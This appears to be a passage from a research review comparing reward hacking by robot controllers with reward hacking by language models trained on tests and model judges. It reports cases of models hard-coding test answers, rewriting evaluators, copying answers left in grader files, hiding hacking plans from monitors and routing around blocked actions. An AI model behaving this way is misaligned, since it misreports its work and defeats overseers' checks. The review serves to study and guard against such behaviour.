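- The mouse cost $24.99 in the product list and $34.99 on its own page.
- The "Add to cart" button changed what the page displayed but added nothing to the cart in the database.
- The completion test required the database to record the order as placed, and no button on the site could make that change.

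No policy could have succeeded at this task, but during training every attempt would have counted as a failure by the policy.

Zhang and colleagues built a system to find and repair such faults. Ordinary programs check for broken links and invalid database fields, and four GPT-4 verifiers check for faults in structure, content, consistency and feasibility. The system starts by repairing faults that block other repairs. Simple program checks alone raised the share of solvable tasks to 53.2%, and a single GPT-4 verifier raised it to 70.4%. The full system raised it to 94.8% and took an average of 18 minutes per website.

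The repair system uses a similar search to check whether a task is fixed, so the 94.8% could partly reflect blind spots in that search. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a second search program and replayed a sample of tasks by hand. The second program found solutions for 92.9% of the tasks, and the replays succeeded for 91.7%. The main result appears sound, but the 48.6% comes from one generation procedure, and a more capable model might do better.

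A solvable task can still have a bad completion test. The search shows that some sequence of actions passes the test, but the test may not match the instruction. If the test checks only that an order was placed, a policy can pass by buying a keyboard when the instruction asked for something else. Repairing invalid tasks would not add the missing requirement to the test.

### Effects on training

Zhang and colleagues trained a small policy with PPO, the algorithm used in Eureka. It has fewer than 10 million parameters and isn't a language model. They removed one part of their method at a time and measured the policy's success on websites that it hadn't seen in training:

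| Version | Solvable tasks | Policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.8% | 58.7% |
| Without checks on database updates | 93.9% | 48.1% |
| Without dense rewards | 94.8% | 42.6% |
| Without the feasibility verifier | 75.6% | 38.5% |

The feasibility verifier made the largest difference of the three. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues put individual faults back into repaired websites. Content errors, such as placeholder text, were the most common faults in the raw websites but often did little harm. Rarer faults that made a task impossible did the most damage, so simply counting faults is a poor way to judge an environment's quality.

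The benefit also carried over to websites outside the project. On WebShop, an established shopping benchmark, a policy trained on raw generated websites succeeded 29.6% of the time. Training on repaired websites with sparse rewards raised this to 37.2%, and adding dense rewards raised it to 43.8%.

The dense reward at each step was

reward = completion + 0.5 × (change in progress) − 0.2 × (rejected update) − 0.01.

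Completion is 1 if the step finishes the task and 0 otherwise, and a rejected update is an attempted change to the database that breaks its rules. Progress is the weighted share of intermediate conditions that the website's current state meets. The mouse task has five: the policy has visited the right product, the price is low enough, the product is in the cart, the checkout form is valid and the order is placed. With equal weights, meeting one more condition adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which offsets the penalty for ten steps. The policy earns reward only when progress changes, so it gains nothing by waiting, unlike the humanoid that could collect reward at every step beside an almost-delivered package.

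Dense rewards raised the success rate by 16 points on repaired websites, but Zhang and colleagues found only limited gains on raw ones. They attribute this to progress conditions becoming unreliable when the website is inconsistent. In the broken shop, for example, a policy could still earn credit for reaching the product page, so training would reinforce the first steps of a purchase that nobody could complete.

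It's unclear how much of this applies to language models, partly because the training algorithms differ. In ReSyn and RLVE, the policy answers each question several times, and the algorithm discards a question if every attempt receives the same reward. An unsolvable puzzle with a sparse reward therefore wastes compute but doesn't change the policy. A wrong reference answer is more dangerous, because some attempts may match it and be rewarded.

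Dense rewards would weaken that protection. Attempts at an impossible task would get different amounts of partial credit, so the algorithm would keep the task and reinforce the attempts that scored highest. This is an inference from how the algorithms work, but it suggests that developers should check whether tasks are solvable before adding partial credit.

### A judge inside the environment

Zhang and colleagues also compared their measure of progress, which was based on the database, with a language model's estimate from looking at the pages. The model tended to overestimate progress when a page looked right but the database was wrong. An environment with sound tasks can still give bad rewards if it relies on a judge like this.

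In *GAIA2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) saw a policy learn to exploit such a judge. Gaia2 is a set of tasks on a simulated smartphone with apps such as email, messages and shopping. Researchers at Meta designed its grader, and human annotators created the tasks, so this isn't a failure of a machine-written environment. The grader compares each action that changes something on the phone with a reference solution. It requires exact matches for items such as email addresses and uses a language model to judge free text.

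Froger and colleagues used an early version of the grader as the reward for reinforcement learning. In one task, the policy had to tell the user which contact shared the most calendar events with them. The policy learned to write a message that began as if to give the answer, then continued with a long tangle of code-like conditions and never named anyone. The judge accepted it, and the strings in such messages became increasingly complex during training.

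This happened in the search tasks, where the only action to check is the final message to the user, so the outcome depended on the judge's assessment of that text. Froger and colleagues added a second check, the same for every task, on the style of the message, and the exploit didn't occur again in their later experiments.

In a separate test, the grader agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 recorded attempts, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. A language model that received all the criteria at once agreed on 72%, and 53% of the attempts it accepted were correct. Combining exact checks with a judge helped. But the 450 attempts came from running various models on the benchmark, and training a policy against the grader will push the policy toward unusual outputs that those models were unlikely to produce.

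This is a grader error, unlike when a coding model tampers with its tests, because the policy only submitted text and the judge marked it wrongly.

### One model as teacher and pupil

In the generated environments above, one model writes the tasks and another learns from them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model for both. The model writes a task as the proposer and attempts it as the solver. Reinforcement learning then updates the model based on its performance in both roles.

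The tasks concern short Python programs. In one type, the proposer writes a program and an input, and the solver predicts the output. Suppose the program reverses a list and drops the first item, and the input is [3, 1, 4]. Python runs the program and records [1, 3] as the reference answer. The model may have predicted [4, 1] when proposing the task, but that error doesn't affect the reference. In the other two types, the solver finds an input that would produce a given output, or works out the program.

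The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If r̄ is the share of attempts that succeed,

proposer reward = 1 − r̄ if 0 < r̄ < 1, and 0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1.

Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. As written, it pays most for the hardest tasks that the solver still sometimes gets right. A reward that favoured the middle would be 1 − 2|r̄ − 0.5|. With eight attempts at a task, chosen here for illustration, the two formulas give:

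| Successful attempts out of 8 | Absolute Zero | Middle-favouring formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Random variation in the measured success rate makes the formula behave more like the description. A task the solver gets right 1% of the time will usually produce no successes in eight attempts and therefore receive no reward. If p is the true success rate, the expected reward with eight attempts is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 0.26. With 16 attempts, it is highest when p is about 0.17, so measuring the success rate more precisely pushes the proposer toward harder tasks.

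The method improved models without using training problems from outside sources. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively on a combined measure of coding and mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 15.2 points on mathematics alone, although all of its practice tasks were about code.

Running a task's Python code gives the correct answer but doesn't show whether the task is worth training on. For example, if a program multiplies two long numbers, a model without a calculator might get the output right one time in eight. The proposer would earn a reward of 0.875 for a task that teaches little beyond careful arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues try to keep the tasks varied by showing the proposer some of its past tasks and asking for something different. They also report that a version based on Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced worrying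 chains of thought, which a reward for correct final answers would not discourage.

### When the model supplies the answers too

Many questions have answers that no program can check. R-Zero (Huang and colleagues, 2025) also has one role that sets problems and another that solves them, and *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes the two roles as improving together to create a curriculum. *LongZero* (2026) contrasts R-Zero with Absolute Zero, which verifies answers by executing code. Without code execution, a system can take a majority vote, using the most common answer among the solver's attempts as the reference.

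A vote measures agreement, not correctness. Suppose that out of ten attempts at the earlier remainder problem, three give the correct answer, 17, two give something else, and five give 52, which has the right remainders but isn't the smallest such number. The vote makes 52 the reference, so training rewards the five attempts that gave it and discourages the three correct ones.

The proposer's reward makes this worse. Half of the attempts agree with the reference, so the proposer gets the maximum reward of 1 under the middle-favouring formula. A clear question on which all ten attempts agree would give it 0. The formula therefore rewards questions that split the solver's attempts, whether they are hard, ambiguous or impossible. The references are likely to become less accurate as the questions get harder, unless the solver improves at least as fast. A reference computed by running code stays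 correct even when every attempt is wrong.

Systems from 2026 extend self-generated training to more kinds of task. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role that writes code to draw pictures, so a model can practise visual reasoning without a supply of images. Dr. Zero trains models that use search tools. It reports that earlier data-free methods often do poorly on open-domain questions, and attributes this to a lack of varied data and tools. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) includes a judge in the loop with the challenger and solver. Python often can't provide the reference answer for open-ended tasks, so these systems need some other protection against shared mistakes.

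### Which failures have a robot counterpart

The broken shop closely resembles a robot scene with a drawer too small for its book. In both cases, a language model writes a world and a goal that don't fit together, and no amount of training can help. The evidence is uneven, because Zhang and colleagues counted impossible tasks, while RoboGen's safeguards only show what its designers expected to go wrong. In RoboGen, GPT-4 chooses the objects and their positions, but an existing physics simulator determines what happens when they move. A generated website needs its own rules for what each click changes, so the language model has more opportunities to make a mistake.

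In both the Gaia2 exploit and the case of the robot arm and the nut, the policy trained on a model's verdict and learned to produce something that the model wrongly accepted. The arm stopped at an early stage of the real task, while the Gaia2 policy found useless text.

When a language model sets its own tasks, it may write tasks that reflect something it has learned wrong, then make the same error when it attempts them. The robot systems don't have this problem. GPT-4 may set a robot arm an impossible task, but the arm's controller doesn't share GPT-4's errors, and training the controller doesn't change GPT-4. In Absolute Zero, the same model proposes and solves the tasks, so each update to it in one role also changes it in the other.

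When code execution checks the answers, such a mistake lowers the solver's reward, so training tends to correct it. But when a majority vote picks the answer, training on a wrong one makes it more common and so more likely to win the next vote. Eureka's reward code could also contain mistakes, but they couldn't reinforce themselves in this way, because people supplied the fitness function F and it stayed fixed throughout the search.

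## How does reward hacking in coding compare with robots exploiting simulators?

Developers train coding models by running the models' programs against tests and rewarding the programs that pass. Unlike the robot controllers, a coding model often works in the same folder as its grader and can read or change the grader.

A coding model can hack its reward in several ways. One is to write a program that special-cases the tests. If the task is to write a function that adds up the prime numbers below n, and the tests check n = 10 and n = 20, the program can pass by returning 17 for 10 and 77 for 20, though it is useless for any other number. A model may also copy an answer that the designers left within reach, change the tests so that any program passes, or end the program before the checks run, in a way that the scoring system counts as success.

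Special-casing the test inputs exploits a weak verifier. The tests still run as intended, so the program would fail if a third test, such as n = 30, were added. Changing the tests or exiting before they run is grader tampering, which an extra test would not catch.

### Answers left in the environment

The closest parallel to a robot exploiting its simulator is a coding model that finds the answer in its working environment. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as analysing server logs. One task was to search a large log and list certain records, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 instead found the finished list in a leftover grader file and copied it, taking two steps. The list was correct, so a check of the output alone would have passed it. Thaman caught the shortcut by logging every file the model read.

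This is a flaw in the environment, like the flaw in the simulated physics that led to the four-legged robot's dragging gait. Neither exploit works outside the environment where it was learned. Copying a list, for example, doesn't help with a log that comes without one.

Widely used benchmarks have the same problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an audit by the coding tool company Cursor. An auditor model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one.

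Rogero also reports that when Qwen's developers blocked certain actions on GitHub, a code-hosting site, the agents tried other commands to get around the block. When an exploit stops working, a coding agent can try another route within the same attempt, whereas a robot controller usually needs further training to find a new exploit.

### Tampering against instructions

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes clear cases of grader tampering. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked o3 to write a fast program for a numerical task. The model's program took the correct answer from the scoring system, which had already computed it, and returned that. It also interfered with the timing, so it appeared almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 replaced the evaluator with one that always gave a perfect score.

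METR found that o3 hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that hacking was more common on RE-Bench partly because the model could see the entire scoring function, although the tasks may also have been harder. The true rates could be higher, since METR's two detection methods each missed hacks that the other found.

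These rates come from evaluations, in which o3 earned no reward for its scores. METR treats the behaviour as a sign of what earlier training had rewarded. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, provides more direct evidence because it examined models during training. In reasoning that Rogero reprints, models planned to make a verification function accept everything and to report success before a test had done any work. They sometimes called these plans hacks. When training also penalised such reasoning, models could learn to hide their plans and keep hacking.

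o3 also seemed to recognise some of its hacks as unwanted. METR showed it one of its own plans and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no in all ten trials. On some other tasks it consistently defended what it had done. METR then added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times:

| Instruction added to the task | Runs in which o3 planned a hack |
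|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods that the designer probably intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| The code will help medical researchers, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 |

With so few runs, the differences between instructions could be due to chance, but hacking clearly remained common with all of them.

DrEureka's safety instruction worked much better than METR's instructions, probably because GPT-4 wrote it into the reward. METR gave its instructions to the policy after training had shaped its behavior, and left the scoring unchanged. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an instruction has more effect when it changes the reward.

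Rogero describes another experiment on this conflict, by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. They taught o3 that the grader rewarded something different from what users wanted. As training progressed, o3 increasingly chose what the grader rewarded. The robot controllers faced no such conflict because they were never given instructions about what people wanted. The humanoid that threw its package received only observations and a reward, which gave it no information that it was meant to push the package.

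### Satisfying a checker without finding the rule

A model can also exploit a verifier without tampering with anything. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles about trains. In a simple case, train 0 has a red car and heads east, and train 1 has a blue car and heads west. The task is to state a general rule, such as "a train heads east if it has a red car". The checker applies the answer to the listed trains and compares the resulting directions with the correct ones. The answer "train 0 heads east" also passes, although it contains no rule.

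Helff and colleagues detected these answers by renaming the trains. The rule about red cars still works if train 0 becomes train 7, but a list that mentions train 0 doesn't. OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, an openly available model, were trained using reinforcement learning with verifiers, and they sometimes gave lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which Helff and colleagues classify as models without such training, gave none. GPT-5 wrote some of its lists in the form of a rule, which made them harder to spot.

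Lists were much more common on hard puzzles, with 458 in the harder ten levels and 40 in the easier ten. They also increased with the amount of reasoning, as GPT-5-mini gave none at its low setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

The model families differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning, so Helff and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of one model, one with the original checker and the other with the renaming check. With the original checker, a gap between the reward and the score on renamed puzzles opened midway through training and kept growing. The gap stayed near zero with the renaming check. The experiment is good evidence that the weak checker caused the behaviour, though it covers only one kind of puzzle.

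The humanoid example closely matches the coding one. The humanoid was told to push the package, and the coding model was told to find a general rule, but in both cases the test checked only the result and not the method.

### The effect of leaky tests

Ordinary test suites have many smaller gaps. Suppose a task asks for the largest number in a list, and all three tests use positive numbers. A program that starts from 0 and keeps any larger number will pass, but it wrongly returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such gaps affect training and registered the main analysis in advance.

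Zhang trained two versions of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 short Python tasks. One earned reward for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of automatically generated tests, about 105 per task. Everything else was the same. Zhang trained each version in five runs of 400 steps, then scored both on 292 new tasks with generated tests.

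The version trained on the original tests scored 0.20 percentage points lower. The upper confidence bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance for a negligible loss. Both versions improved over the untrained model. The weak tests therefore did not meaningfully lower the average score in this experiment, although Zhang notes that it could not reliably detect losses between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

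The original tests did reward wrong code. Before training, Zhang had sampled 16 programs per task from the model and identified the tasks where some programs passed the original tests but failed the generated ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on these tasks failed the generated tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. A developer could therefore predict quite well, before training, on which tasks a test suite would reward wrong code.

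As in rubric training, the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with its group's average. Here, each group has eight attempts. Suppose three pass with a reward of 1 and five fail with a reward of 0. The average is 0.375, so the three that pass are each 0.625 above it. If one of them is correct and two are wrong, all three get the same reinforcement. If all three are wrong, training reinforces only wrong programs. This happened in 11.9% of groups with at least one passing program.

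Still, the share of reward going to such programs did not grow, even when Zhang extended training to 800 steps. For most of the persistent errors Zhang examined, programs that passed the weak tests gave the same wrong output at least as often before training as after. Zhang concludes that the tests selected mistakes the model already made and did not teach it to exploit the tests. The share also did not grow in experiments with two other small models.

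It is unclear why exploitation grew on the train puzzles but not on the leaky Python tasks. Training may reinforce listing the trains as a general strategy because it works on every puzzle. Each leaky Python task accepts different mistakes, so learning to mishandle negative numbers doesn't help on a task about dates. The experiments also used different models and lengths of training, and neither tested this explanation.

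If the explanation is right, robot tasks are more like the train puzzles. A robot usually attempts the same task thousands of times under the same reward, so an exploit that works once will keep earning reward.

### A few bad demonstrations

Language models usually learn from worked examples before reinforcement learning begins, and those examples can include cheating. *Countdown-Code*, by Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), is a test environment based on an arithmetic game. The policy has to reach a target by combining given numbers, using each exactly once. For example, it could make 37 from 3, 5 and 8 with 5 × 8 − 3.

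The policy receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can edit both. It can cheat by changing the test to accept any answer, or by changing the target to 16 and submitting 3 + 5 + 8. Both are grader tampering because they change what the test measures. The robot equivalent of the second hack would be a humanoid moving the target to the package.

Khalifa and colleagues used o4-mini to write demonstrations and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these passed by cheating. The model sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, though nobody had asked it to.

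Without these demonstrations, two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. Several others did so only after training on the demonstrations. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started reinforcement learning with a hacking rate near zero and ended above 96%. Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero even with the demonstrations, so the effect depends on the model. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and repeated the Qwen experiment, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved more problems honestly, so those few examples seem to have caused the hacking.

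The demonstrations also influenced which hack a model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained on them, nearly always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target instead. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviour a model already produces occasionally, although the two models also differ in size.

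The hacking carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a monitoring model classified as hacks rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On HumanEval, these models hard-coded answers instead of disabling the tests, so a general tendency to exploit tests apparently carried over. The exact rates are uncertain because the monitor's agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

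The dragging gait did not carry over this way, even to a real track. Controllers in the original Eureka also start from scratch, so training has no earlier examples of cheating to amplify.

### From hacking to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more worrying kind of generalisation in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used coding environments from Anthropic's own model training. According to Rogero, models that learned to hack these environments became far more likely to misbehave in other ways, including deceiving people, disrupting monitoring and sabotaging safety research. Later training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

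Telling the model in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that the model could then hack without disobeying anyone, so training no longer reinforced disobedience along with the hack. However, Rogero notes that researchers do not understand well why the method works, and that other work has found gaps in it. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it only alongside other safeguards.

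Hacking does not always generalise so broadly. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to hack and sometimes found new hacks in unfamiliar environments, but did not become more broadly misaligned. The difference may be partly because this experiment used only reinforcement learning, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues also trained their model on synthetic documents.

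None of the robot experiments in earlier sections found anything like the Anthropic result, and they could hardly have done so. A controller that only walks or only pushes a package has no other behaviour that learning an exploit could change. It also receives no instructions, so it cannot be told that an exploit is acceptable. A comparable experiment would need a robot policy that follows written instructions across many tasks. Researchers would reward the policy for exploiting a flaw in one task, with and without permission, and then measure its behaviour in the others.

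Permission may also matter less when the exploitation is unintentional. Most of the wrong programs in Zhang's experiment look like honest attempts, and Zhang suggests that they don't involve the cheating that seems to drive broader misbehaviour, though the experiment did not test for such misbehaviour.

### Held-out tests as a fitness function

Held-out tests, which the model never sees, could serve as the fitness function F in coding. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) provides some evidence on how well this works.

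Gabor and colleagues gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems. For each problem, they held back 30% of the tests, up to ten, and let the agents read and edit the rest. A solution that passed every visible test but failed a held-out one counted as a possible hack. Language-model judges also read the solutions, and people checked the suspicious cases.

The held-out tests added little to what the judges caught. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 as a judge caught every known hack and raised one false alarm. Claude Code, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4, wrote three solutions that relied on shortcuts but passed every held-out test. Some legitimate solutions failed a held-out test because they were slow or missed an unusual case. The evidence for the judges is limited, because the data contain only 12 confirmed cases and people did not check every solution that the judges labeled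 legitimate.

A fitness function has an easier job than a hack detector, because it only needs to score a policy accurately overall. Claude Code's results on the 145 sound problems show the difference, using the counts from *EvilGenie*:

| Measure | Solutions counted as successful | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tests alone | 70 | 48.3% |
| Visible and held-out tests | 64 | 44.1% |
| Judges and human review | 61 | 42.1% |

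The visible tests overestimated success by about 6 percentage points, and adding the held-out tests reduced the error to about 2 points. By this measure, the held-out tests worked reasonably well as F, but they were poor at identifying individual hacks.

However, the held-out tests came from the same suite as the visible tests, so they could omit the same requirements. Similarly, the success test for the humanoid's package was separate from the reward but still omitted the requirement to push. Zhang's generated tests were more independent, and the renaming check for the train puzzles directly tested the missing requirement.

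*EvilGenie* also tested finished agents and did not use held-out results to choose between training runs. If developers repeatedly select models by their scores on held-out tests, they will start to favour models that happen to benefit from gaps in those tests.

### Whether capable models hack more often

More capable models use more sophisticated hacks, but Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether they hack more often. Cursor's audit found that they generally do, except among GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which uses tests that contradict the instructions, found the same, except among Claude models. *SpecBench* (2026) found that more capable models hacked less. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup.

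Gabor and colleagues found that Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable, but saw no clear trend over time across all developers. They caution that the decline might only reflect the benchmark's fixed difficulty. A stronger model can solve more of the problems without hacking, so its hacking may move to harder ones. Thaman's results fit this explanation. Some models that almost never hacked on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. In the train puzzles, most of the lists also appeared at the harder levels.

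Reinforcement learning training is more consistently associated with hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after such training in eight test settings, including a sales job in which a model could reach its quota by recording an invalid sale. The later model in each pair hacked more often, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. Across the pairs, hacking rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

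Some of this increase comes from better ability, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on complicated tasks to have a chance to cheat. Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. The one trained mainly on examples hacked 0.6% of the time, and the one trained with reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

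Reward hacking has also become more severe. Rogero reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests OpenAI had given them. The robot controllers had no comparable way to reach other computer systems.

### Who wrote the graders

People wrote most of the graders in these studies, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI-written ones.

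| Study | Source of the grader | Models trained or only tested? |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tasks and scoring code from METR | Tested |
| Helff and colleagues | A checker designed by researchers | Both |
| Zhang | Original tests written by people, extra tests generated automatically | Trained |
| Khalifa and colleagues | A test designed by researchers, with demonstrations from o4-mini | Trained |
| Gabor and colleagues | Tests from an existing benchmark | Tested |
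| Thaman | Tasks and checks designed by the researcher | Tested |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Settings designed by researchers, with existing coding and quiz problems | Tested |

It's uncertain how much language models contributed to the graders in OpenAI's and Anthropic's training environments. Gabor and colleagues suggest having an advanced model write more comprehensive tests, but did not try it.

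The same types of exploit should work on AI-written graders, because a missing test leaves the same gap whether a person or a model wrote the grader. It is harder to predict how often policies would find and use such gaps. AI-written environments might encourage more cheating if they contain more invalid tasks. Nine of the problems in *EvilGenie* have tests that reject some correct answers or break the problem's own rules. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, hard-coded answers to four of these nine and to one of the 145 sound problems, while Claude Code did so on three of the nine and three of the 145. When the tests reject correct programs, cheating may be the only way to pass. Language models have produced many impossible tasks when building websites, so a policy trained on their tests could face this situation often.

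Zhang's generated tests show how adding tests can create this problem. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned reward from the original tests but failed the generated ones, and confirmed only 48% as wrong. In many of the other cases, a generated test rejected acceptable code or used an input that the task didn't allow. A developer who replaces a small hand-written suite with a large generated one therefore needs to check whether the new suite rejects correct programs, as well as whether it accepts wrong ones.

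## Where does the comparison with robots break down?

A theorem from 1999 shows when dense rewards are safe to add, and most machine-written robot rewards do not meet its conditions. This weakens a common objection to drawing lessons from robots, which is that their rewards are dense and physical, while a language model gets one grade for an open-ended answer. On this view, rewarding measurable things such as speed and torso height might leave less room for error.

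### When extra reward is safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked how a designer can add intermediate reward to a task without changing which policy is best. In their method, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

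F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The best policy stays the same whatever potential the designer chooses, even a bad one.

The proof adds up the extra terms over an attempt of T steps:

Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the final state has zero potential, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't change its starting state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) drew attention to this condition on final states, which is easy to overlook in tasks that end.

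In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) recounts the case of a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles because it earned reward for moving toward its goal and lost none for moving away. If each metre of progress earns a reward of 1, a loop that goes 5 metres toward the goal and 5 metres back earns 5 per lap. Under the potential-based form, without discounting, moving back subtracts the 5 earned on the way out, so the total reward for the lap is zero.

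Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about that environment.

### Partial credit for one answer

The same sum applies to a language model that writes one answer and receives one total score. The state is the text so far, and the starting state, s₀, is the prompt. With no discounting and zero potential at the end, the extra terms add up to −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every answer to that prompt. *TACO* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, includes this derivation. Developers train many language models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels out.

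Ordinary partial credit works differently from potential-based rewards. Suppose a mathematics question gives 1 point for the correct final answer and 0.3 for each of four steps of working (invented numbers). In the potential-based version, the four steps raise the potential from 0 to 1.2, and the potential returns to 0 when the answer ends.

| Answer | Final answer only | With ordinary partial credit | With potential-based credit |
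|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no working shown | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, all four steps shown | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |

Ordinary partial credit gives the wrong answer the higher total reward. Potential-based credit keeps the original ranking, but only because the last step subtracts all the credit from earlier steps. It could still help an algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps or tokens, but it adds no information for one that uses only the total.

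Developers who keep the shaping credit at the end of a response lose the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) derives a bonus for the quality of the finished response from potential-based shaping. The potential is zero for the prompt but not for the response, so the bonus differs between answers. The bonus may be harmless if it is too small to make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one, but the version of the theorem that requires zero potential at the end does not establish that.

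The theorem is usually even less relevant to a rubric. The rubric is the whole reward rather than an addition to another reward, so there is no original best policy to preserve.

### Robot rewards without the guarantee

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that Eureka and Text2Reward write dense, free-form reward code without the potential-based form, so a mistake by the language model can change which policy is best. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) adds that bonuses given at every step can favour longer attempts. The humanoid reward had this fault, because it gave more reward for waiting beside a package than for delivering it.

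Some machine-written rewards do have the guarantee. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) builds its measure of progress into a potential, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) does the same with a model that interprets images. These methods still inherit the faults of the reward they add to. For example, if the success test accepts a thrown package, throwing it remains as good a strategy as before.

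Rewards for text can also be dense, so density doesn't distinguish the two fields. Some of the methods that Shan and Shao survey, for example, apply a rubric to each step of a model's reasoning. Eureka worked without the theorem's guarantee because it could use F to select rewards, and it's less clear that language-model developers can do the same.

The remaining differences make the robot results too optimistic a guide to language models where robots have an advantage, and too pessimistic where robots have a handicap.

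### A ready-made measure of success

All 29 tasks in Ma and colleagues' Eureka study came from benchmarks that already supplied a success measure. Mathematics comes close to having one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, reports that when rule-based checkers accept a mathematics answer, it is correct at least 99% of the time. They accept 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, and reject others because of differences in form, such as "0.5" for "1/2". On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

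No such program exists for a question about how to treat a patient. On two professional benchmarks, Mahmoud and colleagues' reference panel of models agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the experts agree with one another. This is reassuring about the panel, but it also means that physicians could not provide an exact F either, because they would disagree with one another.

The robot results are therefore too optimistic a guide to open-ended answers. The best counter-argument is that robot researchers have managed without a trustworthy F. The racing study produced valid drivers without one, and the humanoid's package test was a poor F even though it was an exact program. But the racing system depended heavily on one person's written feedback.

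### The cost of trying another reward

Even with a good F, every candidate reward needs its own training run. One Eureka search used eight GPUs for less than a day, which is under 192 GPU-hours in total and under 2.4 for each of its 80 candidates. If one reinforcement learning run for a language model took 1,000 GPU-hours (a figure chosen only for illustration), testing 80 candidates would take 80,000.

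Published experiments on language models are small by comparison. Gupta and Joshi found that the models rarely exceed 32 billion parameters, and that several central results depend on a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. The robot results are therefore too optimistic a guide to language models, because much of Eureka's success came from discarding bad candidates. Someone limited to one run might have picked the button-pressing reward whose policy never succeeded.

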